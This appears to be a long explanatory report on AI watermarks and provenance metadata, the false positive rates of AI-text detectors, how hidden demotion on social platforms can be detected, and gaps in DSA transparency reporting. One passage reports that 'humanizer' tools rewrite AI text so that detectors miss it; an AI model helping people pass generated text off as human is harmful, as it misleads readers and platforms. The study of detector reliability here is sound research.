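| What the model did to a person's text | Does the AI Act require a mark? | Can Claude's watermark appear? |
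|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | No | Yes, but often too faint to detect |
| Polished the style slightly | No | Yes, more likely as more words change |
| Translated it | No | Yes, throughout |
| Summarised it | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrote it, changing style, structure and meaning | Yes | Yes |

The exceptions remove companies' duty to mark text but do not forbid marking it, and a watermark applied at the model level does not depend on what the user asked for.

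Translation is the case where watermarking differs most from what the law requires. A nurse might write in Polish about conditions on her ward and have Claude translate the piece into English. Every observation and argument is hers, and the law does not require a mark. But the whole English text carries the watermark, and if it is long enough, a detector could flag it much as it would flag an essay that Claude had invented. A platform that demotes all watermarked writing would penalise her for not writing in English. Similarly, an AI-drafted newspaper article carries the watermark even when it needs no visible label because an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it.

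According to the Commission, marking or labelling should not influence a platform's assessment of whether a post is illegal. That helps an author whose post someone has reported as illegal, but not the nurse, because a platform that demotes AI content usually relies on its own policy and does not allege that the content is illegal.

### What signed metadata asserts

Content Credentials can record much more than a watermark, at least for files. The signed record, called a manifest, is a set of statements about the file and is tied to its exact contents. According to C2PA, the record begins with an entry showing that someone created the file from scratch or opened an existing one. Later entries can list further actions, with the time and the software used.

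The standard has three categories for AI work (wholly generated, AI-enhanced and composite) and a code for "human edits", which covers changes a person made, including to an AI picture.

The codes do not measure how much of a work AI produced. A photo in which AI removed a speck of dust could fall into the same AI-enhanced category as one in which AI replaced the entire sky. The standard lets software record which region of a picture AI changed, but this helps only if the editing program wrote that detail and the platform reads it.

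A program can also mistake a picture that AI enhanced for one that AI generated. In C2PA's own example of an enhanced picture, the record first shows that someone opened an existing picture. The entry for the enhancement then carries the code for wholly generated media, because the code describes only that step. A program that searched the record for this code without checking which entry it belonged to would classify the enhanced picture as made entirely by a model.

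A platform can infer almost nothing from a missing manifest. Many cameras and programs never write one, and ordinary actions such as taking a screenshot remove it. C2PA allows software to store the manifest separately from the file, but this helps only if the platform can find it.

In 2024, Meta inferred too much from machine-readable marks when it put its "Made with AI" label on lightly retouched photographs. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash*, several Adobe Photoshop tools could trigger the label even when 99% or more of the image was untouched by AI. Meta explained that retouching tools had added industry-standard AI indicators to the files, and that its software had applied the label based on those indicators.

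The indicators were accurate, since the photographers had used AI tools, but by labeling their pictures "Made with AI," Meta falsely told viewers that AI had produced them. A photographer could not have won an appeal by denying that she used AI, and would have needed to show how little it had done.

The system also treated software that recorded AI use worse than software that kept no record. PetaPixel noted that the indicators were not universal, so a photographer who retouched a picture in Photoshop could get the label while someone who generated a whole scene with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, might not.

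Changing the label's wording to "AI info" was a reasonable fix because the label no longer overstated what the signal showed. Rewording does not solve the problem for the ranking rule Meta announced in December 2026, which exempts content with only minor AI edits. To apply that exemption, Meta's software has to tell a retouched photograph from a generated one, which it failed to do in 2024.

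## How often do automated systems flag the wrong content?

For writing, the error rate depends mainly on the accuracy of AI-text detectors and similar classifiers, such as LinkedIn's. No outsider has published a test of LinkedIn's classifier. Researchers have tested other companies' paid and free detectors, and the best now make very few mistakes on long texts that a person wrote alone. They do worse on short posts, and they often flag human writing that a model has polished. Some free detectors flag nearly everything.

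### Texts that people wrote alone

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-generated. To measure it, researchers need texts that were certainly written by people. Most use writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because almost any flag on such a text is a mistake.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels and résumés to product reviews. They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one built on RoBERTa, an older language model. At a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero flagged 0.7% and the free detector flagged 95%.

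Errors were more common in shorter passages. For passages of ordinary length, the table uses thresholds that Jabarian and Imas tuned for each detector on these same texts, so a platform with its own threshold could do worse.

| Human passages | Average length | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
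| Blog posts | 199 words | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Restaurant reviews, short ones only | under 50 words | 2.5% | 3.3% | not tested |
| Amazon reviews, short ones only | under 50 words | 1.9% | 3.0% | not tested |

The whole collection had only 160 passages under 50 words, so one wrong flag could move a rate in the last two rows by more than a percentage point. Originality.ai rejected some of these passages as too short, and Jabarian and Imas left it out. Many social media posts are this short. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored almost a million LinkedIn posts with a free detector but excluded any under 50 words because they gave it too little text to assess. A platform that demotes short comments based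 on a detector's score is using the detector where it is least reliable.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction, about a tenth of the fiction passages. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai had flagged only 0.3% of the novel excerpts. Those excerpts came from old novels on Project Gutenberg, while Epoch AI used published short stories. Project Gutenberg is a free online library, and a detector company could easily have used it for examples of human prose. The company may also have changed its detector between the two tests. Epoch AI warns that detector companies can update their products without notice, so a platform's error rate could change even if the platform does nothing.

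Finding no errors in a few hundred passages does not show that the true error rate is zero. A standard rule of thumb estimates the highest rate reasonably compatible with that result by dividing three by the number of passages. For Epoch AI's 495 passages this gives 0.6%, but the limit is somewhat higher because there were five passages from each author, so they are not independent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero in 200 human texts, which rules out only rates above about 1.5%.

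In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's commercial model on a much larger sample of 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. That agrees with Pangram's own estimate of roughly one false positive in 10,000 texts, which its chief executive, Max Spero, gave to 404 Media for *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*.

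A free model that Pangram helped develop flagged 1,593 of the same 20,100 pages, or 8%. Visokay and colleagues had set its threshold to give 1% false positives on a standard collection of human English text. On real pages from before 2022, the false positive rate was 4.5% for English pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones, so a platform that relied on the 1% figure would have greatly underestimated its errors. The wrong flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector rather than the prose.

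The choice of model depends partly on price. Pangram charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues could afford to run its commercial model only on a sample. A platform that checks every post has the same reason to use a cheaper detector, and an author can't tell which one it chose. One way to reduce false positives would be to require two unrelated detectors to agree. On 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, the free model and Binoculars, a detector that works on a different principle, jointly flagged only 0.3%. But the platform would then fail to flag more AI text, since it would miss whatever either detector missed.

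A rate per text also understates the risk to someone who publishes often. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so hardly anyone can have used it in that round. Pangram nevertheless labelled 2.8% of that round's essays as AI-written or "mixed", meaning partly AI. Because each applicant submitted five essays, 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay flagged. Counting only the "AI-written" label, the figures were 0.1% of essays and 0.5% of applicants.

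A platform that treats "mixed" results as AI could make over twenty times as many mistakes as one that uses the same software but does not. Even at one wrong flag per 100 posts, a columnist who posts every week has about a 41% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once a year, assuming the errors are independent.

### Texts that a model polished

These tests cover only people who used no AI. The evidence is much less reassuring for writers like the woman with the hospital essay, who asked a model to correct her grammar.

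Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite 642 paper abstracts to improve the prose. The AI detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15 in their original form. After the rewrite, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Among the rewritten abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 80% and GPTZero just under half.

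Whether these flags are errors depends on the platform's rule. They are correct if the rule covers any text a model has reworded, but wrong if it covers only text without a human author. Karr and colleagues required the model to make at least some changes and told it to make the prose sound more human, whereas the essayist wanted only corrections. Their figures are therefore probably too high for her case, though they would fit a writer who pastes in a draft and asks the model to "make this better".

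Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution can accommodate light AI assistance by choosing a threshold that keeps false positives very low, since the detector would then be unlikely to flag lightly assisted text. Karr and colleagues' results count against this. When they raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of polished recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 85% to 80%, and the share GPTZero flagged barely changed. Within that range, at least, a slightly stricter threshold would spare few authors.

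*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles. At the lightest of four polishing settings, its accuracy was 90% if Claude Sonnet 4 did the polishing but 23% if GPT-4o did. Two journalists who asked for the same small improvements could therefore get opposite results if they used different chatbots.

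People who try to evade detectors often succeed. Karr and colleagues put the rewritten abstracts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that alters text to get past detectors, and fewer than 4% remained flagged. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely resistant to a different humanizer, so results depend on the tool and the date. Even without a humanizer, the three detectors Epoch AI tested missed between 10% and 18% of passages in which a model imitated a particular author's style. A demotion rule based on detector scores could penalise someone who openly used a chatbot to tidy her prose while sparing someone who paid to hide a generated essay.

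Detectors also give conflicting results on published work. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human, and it found AI in 10 of the 500 that Pangram had not labelled as AI. Nobody knows which detector was right about each article. An author who gets a clean result from a second detector has some evidence in her favour, but a platform could reply that its own detector catches more AI text.

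Uneven flag rates are not always a sign of bias. Among the 2023–25 abstracts that Karr and colleagues left untouched, Pangram flagged 27% in theology and 2% in chemistry. They attribute the gap to the detectors, and note that long and academic words tend to go with higher scores. But theologians also used such words in 2013–15, and Pangram flagged none of their abstracts from those years. It seems likelier that theologians have started to use AI more than chemists have.

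### People writing in a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven popular detectors on essays by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but almost none by American 13- and 14-year-olds. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which describes the study, attributes the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. AI-written text tends to be predictable, and so does the prose of someone with a limited vocabulary. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When the vocabulary of the American essays was simplified, the detectors flagged more of them.

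The finding is still widely cited, but it describes detectors from 2023, and commercial products have done better in later tests. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, reported that its detector showed a significant gap only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who took English tests, more often than others. This is good evidence from real essays, though people applying to a competitive American programme probably write better English than the average second-language user of a social network. GPTZero also gave the researchers free access to its software.

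Freely available detectors still do badly. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company that employs one of the three researchers. On documents from 2018–22, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors based on simple word statistics flagged practically everything, RoBERTa flagged 93%, and Binoculars flagged almost nothing. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it cannot show that the detectors flag non-native writers more often than others. Even so, a detector that flags 93% of human-written manuscripts is unfit for use on them.

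Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with the version a professional human editor returned. On the older documents, editing raised the false positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32% and lowered that of MAGE from 17% to 8%. The author and the argument were the same in both versions, so the detectors were reacting to style. Human editing could therefore make an author more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on the detector, and she doesn't know which one is used.

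The direction of any bias can also differ between languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native writers of Czech are less predictable than those by native writers, the reverse of the English pattern. A detector that relies on predictability should therefore be less likely to flag the non-native writers' essays. Research on other groups is sparse, according to *BAID* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for such biases, and the evidence that detectors misclassify autistic writers' work is still anecdotal.

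Even a detector with no false positives would flag second-language writers more often if they use AI more. In Isley and colleagues' latest round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Wu and colleagues found that LinkedIn authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India had higher average AI scores than those in the United States and Britain, although their data cannot separate heavier AI use from detector error. Many of these writers may have their own ideas and need help only with the English. A platform that demotes AI-sounding prose would put them at a disadvantage even if its detector made no errors.

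### What LinkedIn's 94% could mean

LinkedIn has not published a false positive rate alongside its 94% figure. The missing rate matters because, even if the system looks for AI-made posts and catches 94% of them, it could also wrongly flag some human posts, for example 6%.

If 400 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, the system catches 376 of them and wrongly flags 36 of the 600 human ones, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. If only 50 are AI-made, it catches 47 and wrongly flags 57 of the 950 human posts, so more than half its flags are wrong. In both cases the system catches 94% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 6% of human ones, but in the second there are fewer AI-made posts to catch and more human posts to flag by mistake.

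In general, if a share p of posts is AI-made, and the system catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the proportion of its flags that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

A lower false positive rate improves the picture considerably:

| AI-made posts per 1,000 | False positive rate | AI posts caught | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
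| 400 | 6% | 376 | 36 | 9% |
| 50 | 6% | 47 | 57 | 55% |
| 400 | 1% | 376 | 6 | 2% |
| 50 | 1% | 47 | 9 or 10 | 17% |

A human author's chance of being wrongly flagged does not depend on how common AI posts are. It is 6% in the first two rows and 1% in the others. But a flag is weaker evidence of AI use where AI posts are rare, so reviewers there should be much more willing to believe an author who denies using AI.

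LinkedIn's 94% figure may be the share of all posts that its system classifies correctly. In that case it could be worthless, because if 5% of posts are generic, a program that flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time. The figure may instead be the share of flagged posts that really are generic, which would mean that 6% of flags are wrong, a respectable result. Under either reading, demoting a human author for dull prose would not count as an error, because the system judges quality rather than authorship.

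The same arithmetic applies to readers who press LinkedIn's "Seems like AI slop" button. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to guess which essays came from AI, in a set where about half were AI-written. GPTZero agreed with the officers on about 68% of the essays they thought more likely to be AI. If LinkedIn members guess equally well, about four in ten of their flags would be wrong where 40% of posts are AI-made, and about nine in ten where 5% are. LinkedIn's requirement that many members flag a post is a sensible safeguard if their mistakes are unrelated, but it helps less if they all distrust the same turn of phrase.

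### How much of LinkedIn is AI-written?

The 41% estimate for long LinkedIn posts comes from Pangram, which sells a detector and so has a commercial interest in the result. According to *Tired of AI Slop on Your LinkedIn Feed?* (Shibu, 2026), the estimate covers public posts from April to June 2026. Pangram also classified 30% of LinkedIn's public comments as entirely AI-generated, and its figures for long posts were 29% on X and 13% on Reddit. LinkedIn disputed the findings but offered none of its own.

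404 Media reported that Pangram collected its data through a browser extension that scans posts as people scroll past them, and used results only from people who had agreed to share them. Pangram defined long posts as those of more than 250 words. The method counts what people see, but users of an AI-detecting extension aren't typical readers. Spero expects the true share to be higher, because these users are more likely to block or mute AI posters.

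False positives alone are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 41%. The system assumed above, which catches 94% of AI-made posts and wrongly flags 6% of human ones, would flag 41% of posts only if about 40% were AI-made. A bigger uncertainty is what "entirely AI-generated" includes, since Karr and colleagues found in an experiment that Pangram flags many human texts after a model has rewritten them. Definitions also vary between companies. Originality.ai, a competitor of Pangram, reviewed 5,000 public LinkedIn posts in July and found more than a moderate amount of AI use in 81% of them.

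If Pangram's estimates are roughly right, and assuming the same classifier catches 94% of AI posts and wrongly flags 6% of human ones, about 8% of its flags on long LinkedIn posts would be wrong, compared with about 30% on Reddit. A platform therefore cannot assume that a detector will be as reliable on its own posts as on another platform's.

### Error rates for automated moderation in general

AI detection is a small part of what platforms automate. Software also looks for spam, nudity and threats, among other things, and people review a shrinking share of its work. Meta said in June 2026 that AI already did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). For some formats, it aims to give AI more than 90% of the review work by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Why Meta plans to replace 90%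 of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

That autumn, Meta restricted President Lula's election campaign in Brazil, the No Kings protest coalition in the United States and a Senate candidate in Florida, and each time blamed errors in its systems (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*). These cases show that such errors can affect prominent political speech at a sensitive time, but not how common they are. Those affected were also unusually well placed to get an explanation.

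The DSA is meant to produce more systematic figures. Article 15 requires platforms to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year, and Article 42 requires the very largest to do so every six months. Under Article 15, the reports must describe any automated tools used, specify their precise purposes, list any safeguards and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The law counts demoting posts that break a platform's terms as content moderation, so these duties cover such demotions as well as removals.

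Article 15 does not define accuracy or error, however, and the choice of definition can change the result enormously. Suppose that a platform's software checks a million posts and restricts 10,000 of them. Five hundred authors appeal, and the platform reverses 200 of those decisions. An independent audit of 1,000 randomly chosen restrictions finds that 80 were wrong, which implies about 800 wrong restrictions in all. The platform could defend any of these as its error rate:

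| What the platform counts as the error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong restrictions as a share of all posts checked | 800 of 1,000,000 | 0.08% |
| Reversals as a share of all restrictions | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |
| Wrong restrictions in an audited sample | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 200 of 500 | 40% |

A platform that reports a 2% error rate based on decisions reversed on appeal may be less accurate than one that reports 8% from an honest audit. Rates based on reversals are especially misleading for hidden demotion, because authors don't appeal decisions they don't know about. A platform could demote thousands of human-written essays by mistake, tell none of their authors and report an error rate close to zero.

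An overall figure also mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Software that recognises exact copies of known spam will rarely be wrong, and if it makes most of a platform's automated decisions, the overall figure will hide the errors of a classifier that guesses who wrote an essay. Article 15 links accuracy figures to the tools' purposes, which is a good argument for reporting such a classifier's accuracy separately.

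Article 42 also requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the EU. This could expose gaps like the one in Visokay and colleagues' study, where the free detector caught about 72% of AI text in English but 36% in other languages. The study had too little labelled text to estimate a rate for each language, so a platform reporting one for Maltese or Estonian will need to collect its own labelled text.

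## Can hidden demotion be detected from outside the platform?

Outsiders can detect some kinds of shadowban. If a platform hides an account from its search results, anyone can search for the account and see that it is missing. A lower ranking in the recommendation feed cannot be checked this way, and researchers who have looked for it in public view counts have struggled to tell a penalty from a lack of interest. No published study appears to have shown that a provenance signal reduced a post's audience. A randomised experiment or the platforms' own records could show this, and EU law lets some researchers request those records.

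### How people come to suspect a shadowban

In a representative US survey from 2022, 44% of people who thought a platform had shadowbanned them had concluded this from a drop in engagement, the most common method. Another 42% had checked from a second account whether their posts were visible. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites these figures, along with interview studies in which people treated a gap in views between two similar posts as definitive proof of shadowbanning. Some TikTok creators believe the platform buries posts about marginalised identities or unpopular politics, and they change what they post to avoid this, so the belief can discourage speech even where no penalty exists.

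Reddit offers a rare chance to check users' suspicions of hidden demotion. It makes extensive use of complete shadowbans, which hide everything a user posts without telling them. On a little-known forum, r/ShadowBan, a bot tells anyone who posts whether Reddit has shadowbanned them. In *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023) treated each post there as a suspicion and counted 94,173 from 52,539 users over a decade. Only 3.4% came from users whom Reddit had shadowbanned.

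They also asked 500 of these users in 2021 what had made them suspicious. Low engagement was again the most common sign, at 16%, followed by having a post removed, at 10.6%. Only 2.7% had found that their profile was invisible to a friend or in a private browser window, which is much better evidence than either.

Some people may have posted on the forum out of curiosity, and others who really were shadowbanned may never have found it. The bot checks only for complete shadowbans and removed posts, so a user whose posts were only ranked lower would count as mistaken. Even so, an error rate of 96.6% suggests that people are poor at judging whether they have been shadowbanned.

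### Why a drop in views is weak evidence

View counts vary enormously even without any penalty. In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) found that views per follower on Twitter/X spanned nine orders of magnitude and were roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve.

If the natural logarithm of an author's views has a standard deviation of 1, about one post in twenty will get less than a fifth of her usual views by chance. A columnist who posts every week will see two or three such drops a year.

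Suppose the platform demotes 1% of posts, and every demoted post falls this far. Of 1,000 posts, 10 will fall this far because of demotion and about 50 by chance, so an author who blames demotion for such a fall will be right about one time in six. She needs evidence besides the fall itself to do better.

The woman with the hospital essay has a stronger case, because forty readers instead of 2,500 is a fall of more than four standard deviations. Under these assumptions, chance would produce a fall that large less than once in 50,000 posts. She can reasonably conclude that something unusual happened, but she can't tell from the number what it was. The platform may have changed its ranking for everyone that week. She may have linked to the council's consultation page, and posts with links do much worse on X. Or the platform may have penalized the essay for AI use.

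Her statistics would help more if they separated followers from other readers. The penalties announced by Meta, LinkedIn and Snapchat mainly stop a platform from recommending a post to strangers, so a normal number of readers among her followers and almost none among strangers would fit such a penalty. The same pattern would also fit an essay that the ranking software predicted strangers would ignore.

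### What three audits could and could not show

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, looked for restrictions that an outsider can observe directly. In April 2020 their software tested more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles. It checked whether Twitter left an account out of its suggestions, left it out of search results even for the exact user name, or replaced its posts with a notice that they were unavailable. They counted an account as shadowbanned if Twitter did any of these things.

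The researchers started from four kinds of account and followed their interactions to other accounts. The share of shadowbanned accounts was 2.34% around randomly chosen users, 1.97% around bots, 0.74% around celebrities and 0.50% around French members of parliament. These figures contain few if any false positives because the tests detect the restriction directly. Similar tests could expose the kind of restriction that Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, took X to court over.

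Twitter had denied shadowbanning and attributed earlier problems to bugs. Le Merrer and colleagues reasoned that a random bug would affect accounts evenly across the network, but the restricted accounts clustered. In one group of 703 accounts that interacted with each other, Twitter had restricted 45%, which a random bug would essentially never produce.

The clusters are evidence against a random bug, but they do not establish a deliberate penalty, because a faulty spam filter could also produce them if people who interact share habits that the filter mistakes for spam. The crawl did not measure feed ranking, so its percentages exclude the kind of demotion that LinkedIn and Meta now apply. In a later study that repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts, shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots, according to Ibrahim and Girmay.

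Galeazzi and colleagues tried to measure ranking through its effects. They divided each post's views by its author's follower count and compared the results across different kinds of post. Excluding replies, retweets and quotations, their data covered 1.8 million tweets about the war in Ukraine and 7.2 million about the 2024 US election.

| Median views per follower | War in Ukraine | US election |
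|---|---|---|
| Posts without a link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| Posts linking to a news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Posts linking to an unclassified site | 0.036 | 0.014 |

The political leaning and reliability of the linked news outlets made much less difference. Galeazzi and colleagues conclude that the algorithm penalises links, but acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause without access to the algorithm.

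A penalty on links is plausible, since a platform loses money when readers leave. But the posts with links also came from different people than the posts without them, and some of the lowest figures belonged to a few very active accounts, including ones that Twitter labelled as automated. Ranking software that only predicted what readers would like could also show these posts less, without any rule against links. Comparing posts with and without an AI mark would raise the same difficulty, because the marked posts might be duller.

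The comparison of individual accounts is weaker still. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, had a median of 0.084 views per follower, while the Russian state broadcaster RT had 0.007. Readers who saw the two outlets' posts shared them at similar rates, which Galeazzi and colleagues take as strong support for a penalty against RT. But their measure assumes that both outlets have equally active followers, and an account with many dormant followers would score low without any penalty.

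Ibrahim and Girmay showed how easily such data can produce a false discovery. For most of April 2026, they recorded 556,946 hourly view counts for 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 political accounts. The accounts took opposing sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. The researchers first compared the two sides on each topic, using only videos about that topic and treating tens of thousands of hourly counts as separate observations. One side seemed to reach fewer people on Trump and on Israel and Palestine, with odds against chance of more than 10^140 to 1.

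The gap vanished when the researchers compared accounts instead of hourly view counts. A video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as its count at two o'clock, so most of the hourly observations added little information. To test both analyses, the researchers reassigned the accounts to sides at random, which removed any real difference between the sides. The hourly analysis still reported a significant gap 95% of the time, while the account-level analysis did so about 4% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

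The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their politics. The pro-Palestinian accounts were typically 3.6 times larger than the pro-Israeli ones and posted mostly in Arabic. Comparing views per follower puts large accounts at a disadvantage, because views do not grow in proportion to followers.

This is good evidence against severe suppression of one side, but not against milder suppression. Only two topics had enough data, with 25 to 31 accounts on each, so the study could rule out only large gaps, roughly those in which an account on the favoured side would have greater reach than one on the other side three times in four. If the logarithm of an account's reach has a standard deviation of 1, a gap that size means losing about 60% of one's views. The main analysis also compared whole accounts, whereas a penalty for an AI mark can apply to individual posts. Ibrahim and Girmay acknowledge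 that separating demotion from audience behaviour would require the platform's logs.

### What platforms report about themselves

The DSA requires platforms to send the European Commission a copy of each statement of reasons (the notice that explains a restriction to a user), with personal data removed. The Commission has published these in the DSA Transparency Database since September 2023, so in principle anyone can count the demotions there.

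In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million statements that platforms had filed over ten days in November 2023. About 93% concerned the visibility of content.

| Type of visibility restriction | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Content disabled | 66% | 81 million |
| Content removed | 24% | 29 million |
| Other | 8% | 10 million |
| Content demoted | 0.08% | 100,000 |
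| Content age-restricted | 0.03% | 37,000 |

Facebook reported 98.2% of the demotions and Instagram the rest. Taken literally, these figures would mean that demotion is extremely rare and that only Meta practises it.

The "other" category contradicts this. About half its entries were described as "Video not eligible for recommendation in the For You feed", and another 38% as "Limited distribution". Including two similar descriptions for live videos, about 98% of the category recorded limits on a post's reach. Counting these entries as demotions raises the total from about 100,000 to almost 10 million in ten days. The official figure is therefore small mostly because of how platforms filled in the form.

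Even 10 million may be too low, because a platform will not file a statement about a ranking change if it does not consider the change a restriction that requires notice. LinkedIn filed only about 38,000 statements of any kind in the database's first 100 days, the fewest of the eight social networks that Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) examined in *The DSA Transparency Database*. Researchers could check whether LinkedIn's filings rose after May 2026, when it announced that it would limit the reach of generic posts. If they did not, LinkedIn is probably applying the new rule without filing statements.

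More recent studies have focused on the database's categories and consistency rather than counting demotions again. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) found that the violation categories overlap and do not fit platforms' own rules well. It suggests that this poor design may partly explain why platforms use catch-all categories, alongside any reluctance to be specific, but it can't measure how much each contributes. For demotion, though, poor design is a weak excuse, since the form had a "content demoted" category and most platforms did not use it.

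The database would be even less useful for finding demotions triggered by a provenance signal. It has a content type for synthetic media, but in the first 100 days X applied it to 99.8% of its statements, most of which concerned pornography or sexualised content. Anyone searching for restricted AI content would have found mainly X's implausible entries. Even a correct entry would not show whether the platform acted because of a watermark, a classifier or a complaint about something else.

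The free-text explanations do not supply the missing information. Kaushal and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described the facts behind all their decisions with only two sentences, one for content and one for accounts. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which examined the database's format and one real statement from each of 25 platforms, notes that the format has no field for what a restriction depends on. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) points out that the statements carry no content identifiers, so a researcher cannot look up the affected post.

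Some entries are also unreliable. X reported no automated decisions in the database, but said in its own transparency report that it took 36.5% of its actions on content by automated means. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automatic removal in their reports but filed no fully automated decisions. Trujillo and colleagues think Meta may have counted human checks of its software's accuracy as human involvement, and they disagree with that reading. Misreporting automation matters even when the platform reports the demotion, because an author's dispute over a detector score could depend on whether a person looked at her post.

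### An experiment that could isolate the signal

The nearest published test is *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), which compared labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. It found no significant difference in engagement and no strong link between a label and a post's position in search results. This does not settle the question, because both groups contained AI content. Creators had also nearly always chosen the label themselves, and those who disclose AI use may differ from those who do not. The study also predates the penalties that platforms announced in 2026.

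Randomly assigning marks to posts would keep differences between creators from skewing a comparison of reach. Volunteers would write comparable posts, and a coin toss would decide which ones carry a mark. With enough posts, the two groups would have similar topics, authors and posting times on average, so a consistent difference in reach would have to come from the mark or something that always accompanies it.

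Images are the easiest case to test. A photographer could lightly retouch pictures with an AI tool that records its use in the file's metadata, then keep the record in half the files and strip it from the rest. The retouching would be the same in both groups, and nobody would have to make a false statement.

Text is harder to test, because researchers cannot add a watermark to a finished essay. Instead, they could have a model that watermarks its output lightly edit half the posts, and a model without a watermark lightly edit the rest. Independent readers and an AI-text detector would have to rate the two groups alike, since otherwise the platform might be reacting to style. Researchers could not use the open-source version of SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, with their own key, because no platform would have that key to detect the watermark.

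The necessary number of posts depends on how much views vary and how large a loss researchers want to detect. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of views and L is the proportion of views lost, the number of posts in each group is approximately

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / [ln(1 − L)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to the usual 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real loss. For a 20% loss and a standard deviation of 1, the result is 15.7 divided by 0.0498, or about 315 posts in each group.

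| Loss of views to detect | Posts per group if σ = 1 | Posts per group if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,410 | 5,660 |
| 20% | 315 | 1,260 |
| 50% | 33 | 131 |

Galeazzi and colleagues' data suggest that a standard deviation of 1 is too low for posts by different authors. In a bell curve with several million observations, the highest and lowest values lie about ten standard deviations apart, so a range of nine orders of magnitude implies a standard deviation of about 2 in natural-log units. Comparing each author's marked posts with the same author's unmarked posts would remove much of this variation. A small study could detect the announced penalties because they cut off recommendations almost completely.

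Comparing posts by the same author works only if the platform judges each post separately. Meta can penalise a whole account for repeated violations, so a marked post might reduce the reach of the unmarked one that follows it. Researchers would then have to assign entire accounts to one group, and posts from the same account would no longer count as independent, as in the TikTok study. With ten posts per account and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the number of posts needed in each group would rise from 315 to about 1,170, from about 117 accounts.

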